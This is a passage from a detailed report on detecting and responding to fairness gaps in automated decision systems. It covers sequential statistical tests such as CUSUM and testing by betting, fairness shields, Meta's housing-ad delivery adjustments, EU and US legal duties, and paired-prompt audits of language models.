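1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The office would get 2.6 false alerts on average. If each week it instead retested all the data since launch, the tests would overlap, and the chance of a false alert during the year would be about 32%. That chance would keep rising for as long as the testing continued.

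*Who Drifted* (2026) shows the same problem in systems where one language model grades another's answers. The paper applied a rolling z-test, which it calls the industry default, to data in which nothing had changed. The test raised false alerts in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so each uses a significance level of about 0.1%. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.30, and each weekly test needs about 1,500 people per group instead of 680. The office would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run. Methods that combine evidence across weeks reduce both problems.

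### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control. It keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds its normal value:

new total = max(0, old total + measured gap − normal gap − slack)

The slack is a small allowance for noise. The total tends to fall back towards zero under ordinary fluctuations, while a lasting gap raises it until it passes a limit and triggers an alert. The University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends setting the slack to half the shift the operator wants to catch, because this gives the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of that size for a given rate of false alerts.

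Take the earlier example of 100 weekly applicants from each group, in which a 10-point gap opened in week 12. The normal gap is zero, so the slack is five points. During the first 11 weeks, the total never rises above 4. It then grows as follows:

| Week | Measured gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +1 | 0 |
| 12 | +6 | 1 |
| 13 | +16 | 12 |
| 14 | +4 | 11 |
| 15 | +13 | 19 |

With a limit of 15, the alert comes in week 15. The small gap measured in week 14 lowers the total by only one point, so the office keeps almost all the evidence from week 13. At this limit, the office would get a false alert about once in ten years and take nearly four weeks on average to detect a 10-point gap. With a limit of 10, it would detect the gap about a week sooner but get a false alert roughly every two years. To catch gaps in the other direction, the office would need a second running total, which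 would roughly double the false alerts.

The calculation above uses a signed gap, group B's rate minus group A's. Many fairness metrics drop the sign or subtract the lowest rate from the highest, so chance alone makes them positive. With 100 people per group and equal true rates of 20%, the unsigned gap averages about 4.5 percentage points. If an operator ran CUSUM on the unsigned gap with the normal gap set to zero, noise would use up nearly all of the slack.

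Narla tested a CUSUM monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after adjusting each model's thresholds to equalize selection rates. The monitor added up any excess over 11 points in the gap in selection rates and alerted once the total passed 10 points. A simulated shift then undid 60% of each adjustment. In nine cases, the alert came within two steps of deployment because the adjustment had never brought the gap below 10 points. In five, it came seven or eight steps into the shift. The other seven never triggered an alert, including one whose gap briefly approached 13 points.

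Tiny groups caused at least one of the early alerts, which was for a model that predicts income from US census data. The model's gap after the adjustment was 37 points, but it was 8 points when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. CUSUM doesn't protect against this, because a measurement error that recurs every week accumulates just as a real gap does.

Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on 48 simulated runs, covering 16 diseases in three synthetic populations. Partway through each run, they made the model increasingly likely to miss illness in patients who had no insurance or relied on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Each window contained 1,200 patients. They set the alert limit as a multiple of the standard deviation measured during an initial baseline period.

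| Alert limit | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 |

The populations differed greatly in ways that can't be seen from the totals. At the middle setting, all 27 false alerts came from one population and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The population with most of the missed shifts had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest limit, even though its shifts were already the hardest to detect. Roy and colleagues conclude that operators should calibrate the limit on the population they monitor. The baseline covered only eight windows, so a longer one might have reduced both kinds of error.

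### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check after every decision. They imagine a sceptic who bets that a system is unfair. She starts with £1 and bets all her money on each pair of decisions, one from each group. Y₀ is 1 if the system flags the person from group 0, and otherwise 0. Y₁ is the same for group 1. Each pair multiplies her wealth by

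1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

The auditor must choose λ, which sets the size and direction of her bet, before she sees the pair. If λ is 0.5, her wealth grows by half when the system flags only the person from group 0, falls by half when it flags only the person from group 1, and stays the same when it flags both or neither. If the groups have equal flag rates, gains and losses are equally likely, so her expected wealth does not change. She rejects the hypothesis of equal rates if her wealth ever reaches £20.

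The chance of a false rejection is at most 5%, however long the audit lasts. Suppose the sceptic plans to stop as soon as she has £20. In a fair game, no stopping rule can give her more than £1 on average. If she reached £20 more than 5% of the time, her average would be above 0.05 × £20, or £1, which is impossible. This is Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the results after every pair, stop early, or collect more data because they look suspicious. An ordinary significance test loses its 5% guarantee if the auditor does any of these things without a correction.

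Now suppose the system flags 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, and λ is 0.5.

| Whom the system flags | Chance | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person from group 0 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | 1.5 |
| Only the person from group 1 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% | 0.5 |
| Both or neither | 66% | 1 |

The typical growth per pair is 1.5^0.27 × 0.5^0.07 = 1.063, or about 6.3%. At that rate, £1 becomes £20 after roughly 50 pairs, although the number of pairs needed varies with luck.

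A sceptic who chooses her bet badly can miss a real gap. If the flag rates were 15% and 10% and she kept λ at 0.5, she would typically lose about 0.4% per pair, because her losses would outweigh her slightly more frequent gains. With the best λ for that gap, about 0.23, she would need around 520 pairs to reach £20. A fixed bet also works poorly if the gap opens late. After 100 pairs from a fair system that flags 20% of each group, a sceptic using λ = 0.5 would typically have about one penny left. If the rates then changed to 30% and 10%, she would need about 125 pairs to reach £20 instead of 50.

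Chugg and colleagues address both problems by using the earlier results to recalculate λ after every pair. The bet starts at zero and can go in either direction. In their simulations, the sceptic's wealth stayed near its starting value while the groups had equal rates. Halving the gap still roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it.

The sceptic can bet only when she has a new decision from each group, so the speed of the test depends on how often decisions arrive from the smaller group. If several decisions from the larger group have accumulated, she uses their average. The test can also weight cases that the auditor sampled with known probabilities, such as the benefits office's random checks of unflagged applications, though heavily weighted cases make it slower to detect a gap.

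### How betting performed, and when its guarantee fails

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. They used data on credit card defaults, US census records and synthetic health insurance records, with gaps of about 3, 9 and 6 percentage points respectively. They ran a permutation test each time a fixed number of new decisions arrived, either without correction or with a significance level that halved at each test.

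Without the correction, the permutation tests exceeded their intended rate of false rejections. They occasionally detected a gap sooner than betting, but only at settings where they also rejected a fair model very often. The corrected tests were slower than betting. Betting stayed within its intended error rate and was almost always the fastest method at a given rate of false rejections. In another experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and betting again did better than the corrected tests. They did not compare betting with CUSUM or other sequential methods, so the results show its advantage only over repeated one-off tests.

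The guarantee holds only if the system is fair at every step. Suppose group B's most complicated applications always arrive at the end of the month. The two groups could then have equal flag rates over the year but predictably different rates in particular weeks, and an adaptive bettor might profit from the pattern. The method may also miss a gap that opens and then closes.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that a related method failed on real forecasts. Detectors built on the same kind of statistics gave alerts in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The forecasts did not meet the detectors' assumptions, so switching to another detector of the same type would not have helped. The paper recommends running the deployed monitor on clean data, counting its alerts, and reporting that number alongside any theoretical guarantee.

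### Being right at each moment or at all moments

A monitor that reports an interval can offer two kinds of guarantee. Cano and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if, at any given moment, its interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. A monitor is uniformly sound if there is at least a 95% chance that its intervals contain the true value at every moment of the run. If a monitor with only the pointwise guarantee runs indefinitely, its interval will almost certainly miss the true value at some point.

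For a flag rate that stays constant, Cano and colleagues give these margins of error after t decisions, where δ is the permitted chance of error:

Pointwise: √( ln(2/δ) / 2t )

Uniform: √( 1.1 × [2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)] / t )

| Decisions | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

Under these formulas, a uniform monitor needs about 5,000 decisions to match the precision a pointwise monitor reaches with 1,000. Henzinger and colleagues built both kinds and note that every uniformly sound monitor is also pointwise sound. The pointwise monitor's narrower interval is enough for an office that publishes one figure on a date fixed in advance. An office that will act the first time the interval crosses a limit needs the uniform guarantee, because it is effectively choosing when to look.

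Neither guarantee extends to the long-run future without assumptions about how the system may change. Cano and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose one system never flags anyone in group B, while another flags nobody for its first million decisions and everyone after that. Their long-run flag rates are 0% and 100%, but their records are identical for the first million decisions, so no interval a monitor reports during that time can be reliable for both.

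A monitor can always calculate the average of the decisions already made. Estimating future decisions requires an assumption, such as a constant rate or a known pattern of change. If the assumption is wrong, the monitor can report a false result with high confidence. In another example from Cano and colleagues, a process alternates between long periods in which one outcome occurs 90% of the time and long periods in which it occurs 10% of the time. The long-run average is 50%, but a monitor that assumes a constant rate would report a bias with high confidence during the first period.

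### Many subgroups at once

Testing more groups produces more false alerts, just as testing more often does. To compare five groups, Chugg and colleagues run four bets, each between neighbouring groups on a list, and raise the rejection limit from £20 to £80. Four bets are enough because if any two groups have different rates, at least one neighbouring pair must differ too.

*E-FairDrift* is for cases where the operator does not know which subgroup will be affected. It first searches for candidate subgroups using signals such as the model's confidence and its errors. It then tests each subgroup separately with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that behaves like the sceptic's wealth. It uses e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction from the hiring study, to select which results to report. With 20 subgroups and the same 5% limit, a subgroup needs a wealth of 20 / 0.05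 = 400 to pass alone. Two can pass together if each has at least 200, and four if each has at least 100. Wealths of 260 and 210 would therefore produce two alerts, although neither subgroup would pass alone. The rule works even when subgroups overlap.

The method detected 53% of medium-sized shifts and 77% of large ones. It did much better than monitoring everyone together and nearly as well as a monitor that knew the affected groups in advance. None of the methods raised an alert in 30 runs without a shift, but this test was intended only as a sanity check. With so few runs, the true rate of false alerts could still be as high as about 10%.

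Very small subgroups need a different calculation. If the system flags none of five people, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known to be 0%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses an ordinary significance test for large subgroups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every rate as equally likely would put this subgroup's true rate between 0.4% and 46%. That interval is too wide to be much use, but it does show the office how uncertain the rate is.

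### Auditing a model that will be replaced

A sceptic who sees every decision can keep betting after the developers update the model, because she is testing whether the system is fair at each step, whichever version is running. An outside auditor may see only a sample of one version's decisions, and a thorough audit can take months, by which time the owner may want to use a different model.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask what an auditor can establish about fairness when the owner updates the model. The owner supplies a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, and says what kind of model will come next, such as a random forest. The auditor then estimates the current statistical parity gap and looks for new models with the same gap. Weak auditing requires finding only one, while strong auditing requires finding all of them, so that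 the owner can choose any of them without changing the gap. According to Ajarra and Basu, an earlier approach required the new model to repeat the old one's decisions on the audited cases, which left almost no room for a real update.

The amount of data needed depends on how many different ways the permitted models could treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with what they call the SP dimension. They prove that weak auditing is possible only if this dimension is finite, and that the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to it. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as much data.

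The researchers tested the method on COMPAS records and on a dataset of school students, replacing a simple model with either a neural network or a random forest. Because they could not search every possible model, they sampled a fixed number of each kind. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the students. The paper's text gives the errors as below half a point, which does not match these figures.

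An approved update keeps the gap the same, so if the old model had a 15-point gap, the new one may have it too. The guarantee also covers only people like those in the audit sample, so the operator still needs to monitor live decisions.

### Deciding how large a gap matters

Like the earlier alert rule that required the whole interval to exceed five points, these tests can look for a gap above a tolerance instead of above zero. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this for many subgroups at once, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In the betting test, the sceptic subtracts the tolerance ε from every result, so each pair multiplies her wealth by

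1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁ − ε)

The auditor splits her starting money between this bet and a second one in the opposite direction, and rejects if either bet grows 40-fold. With flag rates of 30% and 10%, a tolerance of five points and λ = 0.5, the test takes about 100 pairs instead of 50. It takes longer the closer the true gap is to the tolerance.

When a test does not reject, the office may simply have too little data, as when a Clarify interval overlaps the allowed range. The office can conclude that the gap is acceptable only if it has an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance.

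The tolerance should depend on how many people the system affects and how much each error harms them, so it cannot be derived from the statistics. If a system screens a million honest applicants from one group each year, even a gap of half a percentage point in false positive rates means 5,000 extra investigations of innocent people. The office should set the tolerance before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one that lets any gap pass.

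## What to do when a gap appears, and who must act

When the gap between two groups passes the limit the benefits office set, the office knows that something has changed but not what, so it may choose a response that leaves the fault in place. For example, if a software error has inflated group B's scores, raising the threshold would let more fraud through without correcting the error.

### Finding the cause

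A sensible order is to check the data, the mix of applicants, the recorded outcomes, the threshold and finally the model. The data come first because every later check uses the same records. The model comes last because replacing it takes the most work and can create new gaps.

Suppose group B's false positive rate has risen from 10% to 18%, while group A's is still 10%. The office might find the following:

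1. **Data:** A new form left some applicants' rent blank, and the system treated the blanks as zero. Correcting the records and scoring them again brings the rate down to 16%.
2. **Mix of applicants:** More people now have complicated records. Weighting the applicants to match the mix at launch brings the rate down to 13%.
3. **Outcomes:** Investigators reread a sample of old and new files without seeing the dates, and reach the same conclusions as before. The standard for an honest application has not changed.
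4. **Threshold:** The office lowered its threshold in June. Applying the old one brings the rate down to 10%.
5. **Model:** The version used at launch also gives 10% on these records, so the latest update did not contribute.

The data error therefore accounts for two of the eight points, and the mix and the threshold account for three each. Taking the steps in another order would change these shares somewhat, because a lower threshold affects people with complicated records more.

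| Cause | Response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Repair the records, score the cases again and reopen wrong decisions | The office corrects future cases but forgets people it has already flagged |
| Different applicants | Collect better information about the cases the system handles badly, then retrain | The office explains the gap and then ignores it |
| Different outcomes | Restore a common standard, or recalibrate if the true risk has changed | Recalibrating to biased outcomes builds the bias into the scores |
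| New threshold | Restore the old threshold or choose another for everyone | The office misses more fraud or opens a gap on another metric |
| New model | Return to the previous version (a rollback) or retrain | The old version may not suit current applicants, and retraining can widen gaps |

The office also has to decide what to do during the search. If 1,000 honest people from group B apply each month, an eight-point rise means 80 more needless investigations a month. Caseworkers could review every flag before an investigator acts on it, but this helps only if they have the time and authority to overrule the system, and they may also be biased. Suspending the system stops its errors, but someone or something else must then make the decisions. In Amsterdam, caseworkers took over, and their mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

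If the office bought its model, it can change the threshold or stop using the system, but only the vendor can retrain the model. The contract should therefore specify who investigates an alert, how quickly they must do it, and who can suspend the system.

### Separate thresholds for each group

An operator can close a gap in selection rates without changing the model by giving each group its own threshold. If 24% of group A and 17% of group B score above 0.65, the operator can lower group B's threshold until 24% of that group qualifies. Researchers call this post-processing because it changes only the finished model's outputs.

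Setting different thresholds for different groups carries a serious legal risk. Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US credit law also generally bars lenders from considering race or sex when they assess an applicant. In the European Union, treating someone less favourably because of sex or ethnic origin is generally direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions for positive action. An operator that sets group thresholds to avoid one discrimination claim may therefore face another. Improving the data or the model's accuracy carries less of this risk, because the same rule can still apply to everyone.

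Post-processing does not always reduce the gap either. In the September 2026 study that also tested CUSUM, Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses thresholds for each group, to 21 combinations of model and dataset. Narla counts eight evaluations, but two use the same law school records, so there are seven independent data sources. The table shows some of the results for gradient boosting, a type of model that combines many small decision trees.

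| Dataset | Groups | Gap in selection rates before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Race | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| School mathematics | Sex | 23.7 points | 21.5 points |
| Health survey | Race | 9.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Consumer loans | Income | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Agricultural loans | Type of business | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

Across all the models, post-processing narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points. Narla suggests measuring the initial gap before deciding whether to intervene.

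The evidence of harm to nearly fair systems is weak. All four cases come from two sets of loan records. Three of them worsened, but in one the gap grew by only 0.1 points, and the other two compare types of business, such as partnerships and corporations, rather than groups of people.

The five failures among the large gaps have more to do with measurement. Four disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. One racial group in the COMPAS test data contained a single defendant. The fifth failure involved a random forest, a type of model that can fit its training records almost perfectly. Thresholds chosen on those records worked badly on new ones and widened the gap from 24 to 36 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap fell below one point.

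A system can also get worse while the gap shrinks. In the consumer loan data, the model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. Post-processing brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, though only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Post-processing may not explain the whole increase, because the adjusted models also had a different accuracy target, and Narla did not test the two changes separately.

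The loss of accuracy varied too. On the law school records, three models reduced the gap by almost the same proportion, but one lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and another lost only 1 point.

ThresholdOptimizer can also choose between thresholds at random to match the groups' rates more exactly. Narla at first got different results from identical runs. Fixing the random seed made the runs repeatable, but a borderline applicant's result can still depend on a random draw, which an operator may find hard to justify to that applicant.

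### Overriding individual decisions with a fairness shield

Thresholds chosen in advance keep a gap small only on average, so the gap in a short run of decisions can still exceed the limit. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a program, called a shield, that checks each recommendation before it takes effect and overrides some. The shield guarantees that the gap is within a set limit after a fixed number of decisions. Each override carries a penalty, and the shield chooses overrides to keep the expected total penalty as low as possible.

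Suppose a company must keep the gap in acceptance rates within 10 points over 20 applicants. After 19, it has accepted 5 of 10 people from group A and 3 of 9 from group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the classifier recommends rejection. Rejection would leave group B's rate at 30% and the gap at 20 points. If the shield overrides the classifier, group B's rate is 40% and the gap is 10 points.

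Earlier in the sequence, the shield has to weigh an override now against the risk of a more expensive one later. If overriding a borderline recommendation costs 1 now, and waiting leaves a 30% chance of an override that costs 5, the expected cost of waiting is 1.5. The shield therefore intervenes now. In general, it calculates the lowest expected cost from any point onwards as

V(history) = Σ P(x) × min[ V(history, follow x), V(history, override x) + c ]

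Here x is the next applicant's group and recommendation, P(x) is the probability of that combination, and c is the penalty for overriding the recommendation. At the end of the sequence, V is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite otherwise, which rules out any path that ends with the gap above the limit. For selection rates, the calculation needs only four counts: the number of people in each group who have applied and the number who have been accepted. Computing a shield for 100 decisions took about one second.

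Cano and colleagues tested shields in simulations on four public datasets. The models never broke the limits with shields, but without them they broke the limit on selection rates in 44% of cases and the limit on true positive rates in 65%. At a limit of 10 points, the shield for selection rates reduced accuracy by less than nine percentage points on every dataset. The shield for true positive rates reduced accuracy much more in some cases, with losses ranging from about 2 points to about 60. It also requires the true outcome after every decision, which a lender or employer would not have for people it rejected.

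Keeping each period fair does not guarantee a fair total. Suppose a company accepts 10% of applicants from each group in one quarter, when 10 people apply from group A and 90 from group B. In the next quarter it accepts 90% from each group, when 90 people apply from group A and 10 from group B. The gap is zero in each quarter, yet over the half-year the company accepts 82% of applicants from group A and 18% from group B. Cano and colleagues address this by recalculating the shield at the start of each period to account for earlier decisions. In their tests over ten periods, this version stayed within the limit in every run.

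The main objection to shields is that they can treat similar people differently. The only information a shield has about an applicant is their group, the recommendation and the cost of changing it. Two people from group B with identical qualifications could apply a week apart, and the shield might override only the second rejection because the gap had grown in between. An equally qualified person from group A might get no override at all. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions, and carries much the same legal risk as separate thresholds.

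A higher penalty for overriding confident recommendations would limit the damage, because the shield would mostly change borderline cases. But the experiments used the same penalty for every override, so they did not test this. Cano and colleagues also suggest using a shield to adjust the recommendations that a human expert sees, which would leave the final decision to the expert.

Meeting the limit alone is easy. In their 2025 work on run-time fairness, Cano and colleagues describe a rule that, for a single sequence of decisions, accepts the next person if the acceptance rate is at or below its target and rejects them otherwise. This keeps the rate close to the target without using any information about the applicant. A shield's value therefore depends on how well it preserves good decisions, which the fairness metric does not measure.

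### How Meta adjusts the audience for housing ads

Meta built an automatic response to fairness gaps on a much larger scale, for ads on Facebook and its other platforms. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which demographic groups see an ad, even when advertisers do not target a particular group. In June 2022 the US government sued, alleging that Meta's delivery of housing ads violated the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's summary of the case lists a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The settlement also required Meta to develop what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

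The VRS compares the people who see a housing ad with those who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the calculation. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Each time an ad appears counts as one impression. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, so people who use Facebook more count for more. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's impressions. What Meta calls the variance (not the statistical measure of that name) is half the sum of the differences:

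Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

In this invented example, the differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is half that, 12%. This is the share of impressions Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which it estimates with BISG.

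To change the audience, the VRS changes the ad's bids. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

Total value = bid × estimated chance that the person acts on the ad + ad quality

Suppose an ad has a bid of $2, a 5% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.15, so it would lose to a rival worth 0.16. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.17 and the ad wins. The VRS measures the variance repeatedly while the ad runs and adjusts bids up or down to reduce it. The part that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person, but not the person's race or sex.

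### Targets and verified results

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for coverage, the agreement's term for the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a set limit. The targets rose in stages, and Meta had to meet the final ones by the end of that year. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the department accepted, checked the results every few months. The table shows the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from Guidehouse's first report and its October 2024 report.

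| Limit on variance | Early 2023 target | January–April 2023 result | Final target | May–August 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all the targets for the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly every time. However, Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on synthetic data. The department says Meta had to provide any information needed for verification, but Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads.

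Meta also adds random noise to its race estimates to protect users' privacy. In Guidehouse's first synthetic test, the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%. For one ad, 30 runs on the same data gave variances from 2.9% to 26.3%. The noise made Meta's results look worse on average in this test, but it also makes the figure for any single ad unreliable.

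### What the outside evaluation found

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads. The targets count impressions, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal delivery. They also give every ad the same weight, however many impressions it has. Because the target for race has to be met for only 81% of ads, a platform could leave out the largest 19%. Using data on 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that this would exempt 79% of all impressions. They do not claim that Meta did this, and impressions may be spread differently across housing ads.

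They then tested the VRS by running 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. None of the ads were for housing, but labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad switched the VRS on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The 18 pairs that measured sex were less informative, because in 15 of them the variance was already below 5% without the VRS.

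The baseline for these variances is weak. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads themselves. Those ads will naturally be close to their own average, so the experiment is good evidence that the VRS makes the audiences of very different ads more alike, but weaker evidence that those audiences match the eligible one.

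The results for reach and cost do not depend on that estimate. With the VRS on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using a hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less often, which is levelling down. Each pair used two separate audiences to keep the ads from competing, so differences between those audiences could account for some of the change.

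Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label and measured what share of its audience was Black.

| Label on the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| No special label (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The effect was much weaker where no agreement required it. This test used only one ad and three audiences, so other job and credit ads might give different results.

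The extra cost may also be avoidable. Imana and colleagues divided the same $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did. But the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target ads by protected characteristics, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them.

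### After court oversight

The settlement provided for court oversight and outside review until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that period, the agreement no longer requires Meta to meet the coverage targets or have its results checked. In early September 2026, Meta's help page still treated housing ads as a special category, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies. In its instructions for developers, Meta sets the audience for these ads to all genders and generally to ages 18 and over.

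These rules limit what advertisers can choose, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether the VRS still adjusts delivery or how closely delivery matches the eligible audience. They could investigate by repeating the paired ads, which requires only an ordinary advertising account.

### Duties under European and US law

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to a system's provider and its deployer. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for welfare, assessing creditworthiness, filtering job applications and targeting job advertisements. Housing advertisements are not on the list. For high-risk systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 sets these duties:

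- Under Article 72, the provider must have a monitoring plan, and must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies.
- Under Article 20, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply.
- Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
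- Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination could qualify.

The Act does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable size of gap. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some metrics. An operator that kept logs only that long could not calculate error rates for an outcome that takes two years to establish.

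Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Operators should check the dates in the amended Act, because the proposal alone does not change the law.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, which could help providers decide what to measure. Following the draft does not yet give providers any legal protection under Article 40 of the Act. Regulators presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

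The US federal government has moved away from enforcing rules on disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funding.

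Neither step repeals a law passed by Congress. Title VII has expressly covered disparate impact in employment since 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. A rejected applicant can still sue, even if no federal agency pursues the case. State and local rules such as New York City's Local Law 144 also remain in force. An employer that stopped measuring gaps because federal enforcement had weakened would still be liable for them, and would have less evidence for its defense.

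## Monitoring language models whose outputs and versions change

The monitoring methods described so far mostly count decisions, but a large language model writes text in response to a written request, called a prompt. If the benefits office used one to answer applicants' questions, the office might have no flag to count, no true outcome to check an answer against, and no record of each person's group. It would probably also rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which can change or withdraw it without the office doing anything.

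Many language models also have no fixed task. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting one target for these models in advance, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because developers cannot foresee many of their uses. It recommends disclosing the context in which people use a system and testing the system under different inputs and design choices. An organisation that uses a model for one purpose knows the task, so it can still choose a metric.

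### Testing with paired prompts

The main substitute for counting live decisions is a paired-prompt test. It is based on field experiments in which researchers send employers matching CVs under different names. The operator takes these steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the system's real work.
2. Write versions of each prompt that differ only in a group signal, usually a name, and use several names for each group.
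3. Send each version to the model many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
4. Score every answer. The score could be a yes-or-no decision, an amount of money, or whether a reply mentions the right to appeal.
5. Compare the scores within each pair.

Suppose the office uses a language model to recommend which applications to investigate. It runs each of 500 applications through the model twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B.

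| | Flagged with group B name | Not flagged with group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with group A name | 90 | 12 |
| Not flagged with group A name | 28 | 370 |

The model flags 118 applications under group B names and 102 under group A names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Only the 40 applications whose result changes with the name contribute to the gap, so the 95% interval is fairly narrow, from 0.7 to 5.7 points. With 500 different applications from each group and the same flag rates, the interval would run from −1.9 to 8.3 points.

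The office can run this test without outcomes, because both versions describe the same application, and without data on real applicants' ethnicity. But the test measures only the effect of the name, and real users differ in other ways. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly when people write in standard English and 85% when they write in a regional dialect. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B write in the dialect, group A gets correct answers 94% of the time and group B 90%, but a test that changed only the names would not detect this gap.

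Names are also imperfect signals, because they can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, and many users never give one. A paired test therefore works well for detecting direct discrimination based on a name, but it can't show that a system serves all its users equally well.

### Three rounds of startup funding decisions

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) used this kind of test to find out how long a fairness audit of a rented model stays accurate. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins. The profile also named a university, either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country.

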